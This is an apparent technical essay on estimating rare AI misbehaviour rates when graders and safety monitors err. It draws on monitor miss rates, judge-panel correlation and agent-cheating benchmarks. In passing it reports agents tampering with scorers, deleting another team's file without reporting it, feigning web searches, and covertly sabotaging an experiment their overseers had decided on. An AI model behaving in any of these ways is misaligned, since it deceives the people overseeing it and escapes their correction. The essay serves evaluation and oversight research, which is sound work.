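An evaluator needs known positives to estimate s, and these are scarce when the behaviour is rare. The 97.6% that OpenAI reported for its coding-agent monitor is based on only 21 transcripts. The monitor graded each transcript ten times, and five of the 210 gradings were below level 3.

Grading each of the 21 transcripts ten times mainly measures how consistent the monitor is on those transcripts, and adds little about how it would treat different ones. With 21 independent transcripts and the same average, the 95% interval for s runs from about 81% to almost 100%. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the lower end would be only 84%. The interval would be 94.5% to 99.0% if all 210 gradings were independent.

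The choice of transcripts matters at least as much. The monitor caught 100% of the misbehaviour cases in one test set, OAI-repo-sabotage, and 99.1% in another, BashArena. But it reached level 3 in only 69% of gradings of the borderline real transcripts described earlier. Dividing a confirmed rate by 0.99 instead of 0.69 lowers the result by about 30%. Test cases that researchers write, or choose because the misbehaviour is obvious, will tend to make s look too high.

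### Looking for the cases the grader missed

The direct way to estimate how many cases the grader missed is to read some of the outputs it passed. A simple random sample is inefficient because nearly all of these outputs are harmless. It is better to divide them into groups, or strata, read more outputs from the groups most likely to contain missed cases, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

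Suppose a grader flags 560 of a million turns and scores another 5,000 just below the threshold. Reviewers read all the flagged turns, a random 1,000 of the 5,000, and a random 2,000 of the remaining turns.

| Group | Turns | Turns read | Harmful turns found | Estimate for the group | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 | 560 | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| Passed, near the threshold | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | about 145 |
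| Passed, all others | 994,440 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | about 1,490 |

Each harmful turn found among the near misses counts as five, because reviewers read one in five of that group. The estimated total is 380 harmful turns, or 0.038%, and the estimated sensitivity is 280 / 380, or 74%. If the reviewers had instead read 3,000 passed turns chosen at random from the whole million, they would probably have found no missed cases.

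In the last row, no harmful turns were found among 2,000, but up to 3/2,000 of the group, or about 1,490 turns, could still be harmful. Adding the three upper limits gives a true rate of up to 0.19% and a sensitivity as low as 15%. Lowering the limit for the last group to 100 turns would take about 30,000 readings. Stratified sampling finds missed cases with few readings where the evaluator expects them, but ruling them out elsewhere takes nearly as many readings as before.

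A useful stratum can be based on something other than scores near a threshold. OpenAI's monitor gave level 2 to most of the borderline level-3 cases it underrated, so people who sampled from level 2 would find them. OpenAI wrote in the card that it was building more stages to pick out unusual cases from levels 1 and 2. For Zhang and colleagues' coffee-ordering agent, the language model's notes on suspected bugs already provided a stratum.

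### How Pinterest measures rare violations

The image-sharing site Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. It counts views because a post that nobody sees does little harm. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

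Pinterest's existing safety models give each post a risk score. The system draws a sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant so that every viewed post has some chance. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the system estimates the rate as

estimate = Σ(C × Y / q) / Σ(C / q),

where C is a post's number of views, Y is 1 if the grader flags it and 0 if not, and q is its chance of selection on each draw. Dividing by q undoes the deliberate tilt towards risky posts. The risk scores therefore affect the precision of the estimate without biasing it, even when they are poor.

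This design raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation with a true rate of about 0.5%, it made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone did. Favouring posts with high risk scores more strongly can widen the interval. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk scores to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the standard design, because a few posts with very small chances of selection dominated the estimate.

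The same weights magnify some grading mistakes. C/q is nearly proportional to 1 divided by the risk score, because q is nearly proportional to C times the risk score. A flag on a post with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 50 times as much as a flag on one with a score of 0.5. If the low-risk post is harmless, that one false positive can visibly raise that day's estimate. The system checks for days when a few posts have this much influence.

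#### When Pinterest corrects the rate

The example with θ and f at 0.1% comes from Dobi and colleagues' analysis of grader error. That analysis led them to tune the grader's instructions for the lowest false positive rate that keeps sensitivity acceptable. To estimate s and f, people label a random part of each day's sample, and the team applies the sampling weights to those labels too. Without the weights, a grader that makes more mistakes on popular posts would look more accurate than it is, because those mistakes affect the most views.

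Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. The team applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimate of f reaches about a tenth of the reported rate, or when the difference between the grader's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect, typically 5% to 6.5% of the rate.

The one-tenth rule limits false positives to about a tenth of all flags, but it does not limit the total error. When f is exactly a tenth of a low reported rate p, the true rate is about 0.9p/s. With s = 0.90 that equals p, so false positives and misses cancel at the point where the rule first calls for correction. With s = 0.50 the true rate is 1.8p, so the uncorrected figure is just over half the true rate. An evaluator who adopts the rule should also set a minimum for s, as Pinterest does through its quality checks.

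The rule also needs a good estimate of f. For a reported rate of 0.1%, an evaluator would have to show that f is below 0.01%, which requires the grader to classify about 30,000 known negatives without a mistake. Dobi and colleagues therefore base the number of posts that people check mainly on how many harmless ones they need. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't work out how often the correction applies.

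Because grader error at low rates mostly pushes the estimate upwards, the team treats a sudden rise as suspect. It runs the grader again on the same posts and sends the flagged posts with the most influence to policy experts, who usually find that false positives are borderline posts. If the grader was at fault, the team estimates s and f again and corrects the affected days. This procedure is sensible for rises, but the reported rate can also fall because the grader has started to miss more violating posts.

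### Forecasts that share a grader with the outcome

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast that its grader would flag the model for harassment 0.056% of the time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the forecasting method on earlier models. Each new model, like GPT-5.5, wrote replies to conversations with its predecessor. GPT-5 Thinking labelled these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then did the same for the model's real replies after release.

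Across 60 combinations of category and model, the forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the measured rate after release was 35.2.

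Forecast and outcome came from the same fixed graders, which Williams and colleagues describe as validated but possibly imperfect. The correlation therefore shows that the method predicts what the graders will flag, not that the flags are right. If the models never misbehaved and the false positive rate f ranged from 0.001% to 0.3% across categories, forecast and outcome would both reproduce each category's f, and their correlation would be close to 1. If instead the graders made no false positives but missed nine tenths of the real cases in every category, the correlation would be the same as with perfect graders, because multiplying every rate by the same number only shifts the points on a logarithmic scale.

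False positives can make a forecast look more accurate than it was when they raise both the forecast and the measured outcome. For harassment by GPT-5.4, the forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 turns and the outcome was 63.4, which is 1.7 times as high. If the grader had an s of 0.90 and wrongly flagged 30 of every 100,000 harmless turns, the true rates would be about 7 and 37, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about five.

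The comparison can test the simulation itself. The mismatch described earlier, when GPT-5.4 wrote new replies to its own conversations, shows that the method of generating replies contributed to the errors. Williams and colleagues calculated that without this problem, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The harassment forecasts were too low for all three models:

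| Model | Forecast per 100,000 turns | Flagged after release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

If GPT-5.5's forecast fell short by as much, the grader would flag about 0.10% of its real turns rather than the forecast 0.056%. The shortfall may be smaller now, because OpenAI has since changed the part of the process it suspected of causing most of the mismatch. Either way, the 0.056% is an estimate of p. Estimating θ from it would require human review of flagged turns and some evidence about s.

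### When the grader finds nothing

Sometimes the reported count is zero. If the grader flags none of n outputs, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Since sθ can't be larger than p,

θ < 3 / (n × s).

When the grader flags no outputs, there are no false positives, so its sensitivity (s) is the only grader error rate that affects the upper bound on the true rate. For 100,000 outputs, that bound is 0.0033% if s is 0.90 and 0.015% if s is 0.20. The evaluator should use a cautiously low value of s rather than the best estimate, because overestimating s makes the bound too low.

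In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's monitor rated 0.01% of the coding agent's simulated turns as level 3 and none as level 4, the most severe. OpenAI took this as further evidence that the model has a low propensity for severe misalignment. Bounding the level-4 rate would require knowing the monitor's sensitivity to level-4 cases, but the 97.6% and 69% figures are for level 3. A human reviewer would find any level-4 cases that the monitor had rated as level 3, but cases it rated lower would probably go unread.

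The check of the coffee-ordering agent, which flagged none of 100 conversations, is the extreme case. It caught none of the 23 defects that people found, so Zhang and colleagues calculate that its sensitivity was at most about 14%. But the formula divides by the lower limit for sensitivity, which here is zero, so there is no upper bound and the result is compatible with a defect in every conversation. Someone who assumed perfect sensitivity would instead conclude that fewer than 4% had a defect.

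#### Searching for misbehaviour nobody has listed

Williams and colleagues found no new type of misbehaviour in an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They had specified in advance that such a result would rule out any new type occurring at a rate of 0.00286% or more.

They reasoned that, at that rate, a behaviour would appear in the sample 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types of behaviour, so the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. They also assumed that the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times.

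This last assumption replaces s. If the audit detects only a fifth of the cases and has to detect ten before it identifies a type, the threshold rises fivefold, to about 0.014%. If the audit can't detect a certain type at all, that type has no threshold. The evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which that behaviour first appeared. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

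The sample is too small to reliably include the rarest failures, however good the grader is. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause failures and then reweighting the results, much as Pinterest does with risky posts. They add that this would miss a failure that depends on a new model's new ability if no conversation with the older models gives the new model a chance to use that ability.

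## What if the reference labels are wrong too?

The corrections so far treat the reference labels as true, but the people who write them get tired, skim long outputs and miss technical errors. Suppose people label 10,000 outputs from a model with a true rate of 10%. They miss 4% of the 1,000 harmful outputs and wrongly mark 2% of the 9,000 harmless ones, so they call 1,140 outputs harmful. The example grader (s = 0.90, f = 0.05) flags 1,350. Its error rates measured against the human labels depend on whether it makes mistakes on the same outputs as the people.

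| Reference labels | Measured s | Measured f | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 450 of 9,000 (5.0%) | 10% |
| Human labels, mistakes unrelated to the grader's | 873 of 1,140 (77%) | 477 of 8,860 (5.4%) | 11.4% |
| Human labels, every mistake shared by the grader | 1,080 of 1,140 (95%) | 270 of 8,860 (3.0%) | 11.4% |

If the mistakes in the reference labels are unrelated to the grader's, the grader looks worse than it is. People wrongly marked 180 harmless outputs as harmful, and the grader correctly passed 171 of them, but each of those passes counts as a miss. If the grader instead makes the same mistakes as the people, it flags all 180 outputs, those flags count as correct, and it looks better than it is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes both effects and warns that even small errors in the reference can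 badly distort accuracy figures.

The corrected rate is 11.4% in both cases because people labelled that share of the outputs harmful. When the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs being scored, Rogan–Gladen and PPI both estimate the rate the labellers would report if they read every output, so they remove the grader's bias but not the labellers'.

If the evaluator uses these error rates to correct the results for another model with a true rate of 2%, the corrected rate is 1.8% when the grader's mistakes are unrelated to those in the reference labels and 4.0% when the two share mistakes. The correction is therefore worse when mistakes are shared, even though the grader looked excellent in that calibration.

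### Correcting the labellers

An evaluator who knows the labellers' own sensitivity s_h and false positive rate f_h can correct their labels too. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas for this in medicine. The Rogan–Gladen formula, applied to the share that people call harmful, gives the true rate θ. If their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, the grader's sensitivity is

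s = (b − f_h p) / [(s_h − f_h)θ],

where b is the share of outputs that both the people and the grader call harmful. In the second row of the table, b is 8.73% and the formula gives the right answer, 90%. In the third row b is 10.8%, and the formula gives a sensitivity of 112%. An impossible result like this reveals that the mistakes are not independent, but milder dependence can produce a plausible wrong number.

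To learn s_h and f_h, the evaluator needs labels it trusts more than the reference labels, for example from experts who re-label a random sample. Reviewing only the outputs on which the grader and the labellers disagree takes less work, but it is one-sided because labels can only change in the grader's favour. In the third row, such a review would find nothing to fix, because the labellers and the grader agree on all 220 wrong labels. This one-sidedness may partly explain why one of FAR.AI's measured miss rates fell after such a review.

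Reference errors do less harm when an evaluator only wants to know which of two graders is better. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. An evaluator risks this bias by using one company's model to write the reference labels and then comparing that company's grader with a rival's.

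### Rates below the labellers' own error rate

If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of outputs and careful people wrongly label 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, they will report a rate of about 1.1%, and roughly ten in eleven of their positives will be wrong. To recover the 0.1% by subtraction, an evaluator would have to know the labelers' false-positive rate, f_h, to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and they can't learn that from a correction based on these labels.

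Having people review only the outputs that the grader flags lowers this floor, because they can't wrongly confirm anything else. In the earlier example of 56 flags in 100,000 turns, reviewers who wrongly confirm 5% of harmless flagged outputs would confirm about three even if the model never harassed anyone. But flagged outputs are often hard for people to judge too. If reviewers wrongly confirmed half of the 56, they would report 28 cases, the same number that the example treated as real. A second reviewer catches mistakes caused by inattention, but not those caused by a misunderstanding that both reviewers share.

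### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Two careful people can read the same output, understand the instructions and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Suppose that, of 1,000 outputs, everyone calls 100 harmful, 40% of people call another 100 harmful, and nobody calls the other 800 harmful. The true rate is 10% if an output counts as harmful when most people say so, but 20% if 30% of people are enough. Labels from one randomly chosen person per output would give a rate of 14% on average.

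The three figures differ because they measure different things, not because anyone made an error. Changing the threshold changes θ. A correction based on majority labels estimates the 10% rate and one based on single labels estimates the 14% rate, so no error correction can reconcile two evaluations that use different thresholds. The evaluators have to agree on a definition or publish the rate at several thresholds.

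*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how rating indeterminacy affects the choice of a grader. A rating is indeterminate when more than one answer is reasonable. Most validation studies still force raters to choose one answer. The alternative is to ask for a "response set", meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable.

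An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), breaks the observed ratings of an output into parts:

observed choices = F × E × r.

Here r lists the share of raters who, on careful reading, would accept each response set, meaning each possible set of acceptable answers. The matrix E describes their lapses, and F describes how they narrow a response set down to one answer. Suppose 30% of raters choose "harmful". Perhaps 30% accept only that answer, or perhaps 60% accept both and half of them pick "harmful". Guerdan and colleagues proved that even without lapses, forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the form has an option for every response set, including one like "both are reasonable".

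Forced choice can also create disagreement between people and a grader when both would rate either label acceptable. If people then tend to pick "not harmful" and the grader tends to pick "harmful", a validation study will count false positives.

#### Which grader looks best

The evaluator must then combine several people's ratings into one standard. Suppose four of ten raters choose "harmful" and three others would also have accepted it. The output is "not harmful" by majority vote, but "harmful" if the rule is that at least half the raters must accept that label, because seven of them do.

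Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on Civil Comments, a set of online comments rated for toxicity. One rating option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows what share of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried several values for that share and measured how often each grader made the same allow-or-suppress decision as the raters, counting a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label.

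| Share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude ranked best in every row by agreement with the majority label, while Mistral ranked best in every row by a measure that compares the full distributions of ratings. Each model is a very poor choice at one end of the table.

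Mistral Small probably called nearly every comment toxic, which would explain its column. Raising the assumed share can only change comments from non-toxic to toxic, and the model matches people perfectly once their standard counts almost every comment as toxic. Labeling nearly everything toxic would make the model useless for telling comments apart, despite that perfect match.

The final paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Graders chosen using forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. In the earlier version's simulations, raters' lapses affected the choice of grader less than forced choice did, because lapses in the human labels affect the comparison with every grader. But lapses considerably distorted the estimated rates. With one rating per output, the decision differed from the whole rater population's on 30% of outputs.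 Collecting three ratings helped more than any other change the researchers tried.

### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Medical and veterinary researchers often have no trustworthy reference at all. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two imperfect tests can be enough. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the three assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' mistakes are independent once the true status is known. For two graders, the share of a model's outputs that both flag is then

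s₁s₂θ + f₁f₂(1 − θ).

Similar equations hold for outputs that only one grader flags and for those that neither flags. Two models give six independent numbers, three each, which is enough to solve for the two graders' sensitivities and false positive rates and the two models' true rates. The evaluator also has to assume that J is positive, because swapping "harmful" and "harmless" throughout would fit the numbers equally well.

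Independence matters most. Suppose two graders both have the example grader's error rates, and they label unlimited outputs from model A, with a true rate of 2%, and model B, with a true rate of 20%. When one grader makes a mistake, the other makes the same one some of the time. Solving the equations gives:

| Mistakes | Estimated s | Estimated f | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
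| Shared half the time | 95% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 21.2% |
| Always shared | 100% | 0% | 6.7% | 22.0% |

When two graders always agree, the method estimates that both are perfect and returns the uncorrected rates. We can't tell from the data whether this estimate is wrong, because six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly in every row.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why independence often fails in medicine: different tests may measure the same biomarker, and all of them may be less sensitive to mild cases. Language-model graders likewise learn from similar text and may miss the same borderline outputs. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that adding terms for shared mistakes to the equations leaves more unknowns than the data can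 determine. The analyst must then use outside knowledge about which tests fail together.

Even if every assumption holds, the Hui–Walter method can't measure very low false positive rates precisely. According to *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study with 50,000 samples would measure a specificity of 99.9% to within about 0.4 percentage points, so an evaluator couldn't tell a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.4%.

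#### Dawid–Skene

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method is meant for larger panels of graders. It usually starts with the majority vote and uses it to estimate each grader's error rates. It then recalculates the probability that each output is harmful, giving more weight to graders that seem more accurate. It repeats the two estimation steps until the estimates barely change.

The method multiplies the evidence from different graders as if their mistakes were independent. A flag from the example grader multiplies the odds of harm by s/f, or 18. At a true rate of 2%, one flag makes an output 27% likely to be harmful, and flags from two independent graders make it 87% likely. If the second grader always copies the first, the correct figure after two flags is still 27%, not 87%. Graders that share mistakes also agree more often, so the method tends to treat them as accurate and give them extra weight.

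### How much a panel of graders knows

If three copies of the example grader made independent mistakes, a majority vote would cut the false positive rate from 5% to 0.7% and raise sensitivity from 90% to 97%. If they always made the same mistakes, voting would change nothing. In recent measurements, graders on real panels shared enough of their mistakes to lose much of the benefit of voting.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the reference. For k graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

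k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The average correlation between graders was 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The graders were wrong on 9.1% of the items where all nine agreed. Graders in the Coin Flip audit also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

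Part of this could be real disagreement about ambiguous sentences rather than shared mistakes, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on this dataset (70.7%) and slightly better on another. On three of four datasets, the best single grader beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but an evaluator needs trusted labels to identify that grader.

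*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on datasets including PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains pairs of answers labelled with human preferences about safety. Errors by GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60 on these pairs and 0.56 on RewardBench, a general test of graders. The three models therefore count as about 1.4 independent votes, although they come from different companies. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was lower than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

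Mixing strong models with weaker ones helped more than mixing companies. On the safety pairs, six frontier models provided about two effective votes. Adding five small open models raised the number to 3.1 and increased the majority vote's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. On RewardBench, however, the three-company panel remained the most accurate. An evaluator should choose a panel by testing it on trusted labels, since a higher number of effective votes doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

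A low correlation doesn't show that a panel is sound either. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where graders with a known bias had strongly backed the losing answer. The measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel of ten appeared to have 6.0 effective votes instead of 3.4, even though its majority decisions became less reliable.

Counting votes as separate outputs also makes error bars too narrow. In one part of RewardBench, a test that pooled all ten graders' votes found a significant difference in 79% of resampled sets of 100 pairs, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

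Majority voting can also override expert judgment. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coding expert prefers a terse, correct answer and two generalists prefer a polished one with a fatal bug. Pooling their verdicts ranks the faulty answer first, and collecting more verdicts makes that ranking look more certain.

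### What ordinary error bars leave out

Most evaluations use one grader with one set of instructions, so their confidence intervals can't show how much either choice affected the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this effect on 141 answers by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. Three graders labelled every answer under five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words), with eight runs of each combination. This produced 50,760 labels and cost about $12.

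Disagreement between graders about which particular answers were unsafe was the largest source of variation, at 43.9%. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The wording figure is a lower bound, because a language model wrote the variants as close paraphrases. The shares also depend on the statistical model. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and under a model better suited to such lopsided data, grader disagreement accounted for 87% of the variation.

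In simplified form, the variance of the reported rate is

σ²(outputs)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(outputs × graders)/(N × M) + …

for N outputs, V wordings and M graders. A larger test shrinks the first and third terms but not the second, and it does nothing about one grader being stricter overall than another. The ordinary standard error from a single setup was 43% too small. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the target 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other sources.

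Three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 3%. On a fixed budget, Messing projects a modest gain of 9% from using fewer outputs and more graders.

These wider intervals show how much a result depends on the setup, but they can still miss the true rate. If all three graders pass the same harmful answer, that answer adds nothing to the measured disagreement. Messing notes that averaging over graders does not remove any bias they share.

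A developer can also exploit the variation by trying several setups and publishing the most flattering result. In a simulation based on the safety data, this improved the reported score by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about equal to the share of answers labelled unsafe.

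## How can a published result be tested without its grader's error rates?

Most published results come without s or f, so readers can't apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. They can still work out how large a grader's errors would have to be to overturn a conclusion, and the reported rates limit what s and f can be. Gray Swan's December 2026 results on cheating by AI agents suit this check because they range widely, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

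Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios and run each new model on them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company runs each of 25 scenarios, drawn from 11 environments, five times, for about 125 runs per model. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using and never reported it. The tracker's front page defines the score and links to a methodology page but gives no error rates for the grading, so the calculations here use only the scores.

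### Limits from the lowest and highest rates

Suppose first that the grader's error rates are the same for every model and that J is positive. Every reported rate then lies between f and s. The lowest rate in the table is 0.8% and the highest is 62.8%, so f is at most 0.8% and s, the share of cheating the grader catches, is at least 62.8%.

Putting these limits into (p − f) / (s − f) gives a range for each true rate. The lower end uses f = 0.8% and s = 100%, and the upper end uses f = 0% and s = 62.8%.

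| Model | Reported rate | Possible true rate | Largest share of flags that could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0% to 1.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 3.3% to 6.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 7.3% to 12.7% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 17.9% to 29.6% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 50.5% to 81.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 62.5% to 100% | 0.5% |

False positives could account for GPT-6.2 Astra's entire score, but they hardly affect the high rates. Cheating that the grader misses is a bigger concern for those rates, since Grok 4.7 could be cheating in four fifths of its runs.

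The 0.8% cap applies to the average of f over the 25 scenarios, so f could be as high as 20% in one scenario if it were zero in the other 24.

Because of sampling error, f could be higher than the lowest score, 0.8%. One flagged run in 125 would produce exactly that score, and the 95% interval for that result is about 0.02% to 4.4%. (Some scenarios must have had more or fewer than five runs, because scores such as 4.1% are not multiples of 0.8%.) The lowest of 20 scores also tends to be low partly by luck. With a more cautious cap of 4.4% on f, Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheats in at least 61% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in at least 3.8%, but Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be zero.

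The cap on the grader's false-positive rate, f, is tighter when many models score zero. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated AI company whose staff had decided to run an experiment over the model's objections. GPT-5.5 graded 20 runs per model. It labelled 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as covert sabotage, one of Kimi K2.6's and none of the other ten models' 200. If f is the same for every model, it is below about 1.5% (3/200) with 95% confidence, so on average fewer than one of Gemini's 11 flags would be false.

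The grader's most likely mistake in this test is confusing covert sabotage with interference that the model openly admitted. The grader labeled about 70 runs from the other ten models as open interference. If it often mistook open interference for covert sabotage, it should have labeled some of these models' runs as covert sabotage too. It labeled none that way, which suggests that it makes this mistake less than about 4% of the time.

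### How much differential error would erase a gap?

These limits assume that the grader's error is the same for every model, which nobody has shown for Gray Swan's grading. If f can differ between models, each model's f is limited only by its own reported rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% could all be false positives. A less extreme assumption is that f differs between models by at most D, so that no model's f exceeds the lowest reported rate plus D. With D at 10 points, Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheats in at least 58% of runs and Grok 4.7 in at least 45%, but the minimum falls to 9% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and to zero for Gemini 4 Neon.

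For a comparison between two models, it helps to turn the question round and calculate the tipping point, the difference in error rates at which the reported gap would vanish. Call the lower-scoring model A and the higher-scoring one B, and suppose they really cheat equally often. If the grader's only mistakes are false positives on B, they must make up the whole gap, which requires

f_B = (p_B − p_A) / (1 − p_A).

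If the grader's only errors are misses, the two true rates can be equal only if the sensitivities have the same ratio as the reported rates, s_A / s_B = p_A / p_B.

| Models compared | False positive rate on the higher-scoring model | Or: sensitivity for the lower-scoring model, if it is 90% for the other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) | 3.3% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 4.1% | 46% |
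| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 11.5% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 62.5% | 1% |

Audits of other graders show which of these differences are realistic. Eiras and colleagues found that f changed by 6 to 8 points when answers were rewritten as stories, and Fiedler found that f was 24 points higher for one model than for another on biology questions. A difference of 3.3 points is smaller than any of these, so it is realistic. Making GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash equal would take a difference of 62.5 points, which is far larger than any of them, so grader error can't plausibly explain the gap between those two models.

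A gap of 3.3 points may be harder to reach than the audits suggest. The graders that Eiras and colleagues tested flagged at least 10% of harmless answers before the rewriting, which changed f by a factor of 2.5 at most. Gray Swan's grading flags at most 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's honest runs, so to reach 3.3 points it would have to flag about five times as large a share of Claude Opus 5.5's. But much larger ratios do occur, as in Fiedler's case, where f rose from 1% to 25%.

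Much depends on the grader. An agent's writing style might affect the grade given by a language model that reads the agent's account of its work, but it won't affect the result of a program that checks whether a file is gone.

In the sabotage evaluation, the grader flagged 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs. For false positives alone to plausibly explain this, the grader's false positive rate, f, would have to reach about 32% for that model, yet the grader flagged none of the 200 runs from the other ten models.

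#### Only 25 scenarios

The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is weak evidence even with perfect grading. It is about one flagged run for one model and five for the other, and two equally honest models would differ by that much about 20% of the time. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%.

The choice of scenarios adds to this. Each of the 25 scenarios can add up to four percentage points to a score, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Replacing one scenario could therefore create or remove a gap of 3.3 points. Running the same scenarios more often would not prevent this.

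Models with close scores on one set of tasks may not have close scores on another. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% on the tracker. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on another cheating benchmark, which is still in development. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so this doesn't show that either grader is wrong.

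### Planning a small audit

A tipping point shows which errors could overturn a claim, so people need to relabel only the outputs where those errors can occur. The number of outputs to relabel depends on the claim. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to prevent their use in training data, so it would probably have to do the relabeling itself or give someone else access.

Reviewers can test the claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half of its runs by checking only the runs the grader flagged, because any cheating it missed could only strengthen the claim. The grader flagged about 79 of the 125 runs, so the claim fails only if more than about 20% of those flags are wrong. Reviewers could read 30 randomly chosen flagged runs and accept the claim if at most two flags are wrong. They would accept it only about 4% of the time if 20% of all the flags were wrong, and about 81%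 of the time if 5% were.

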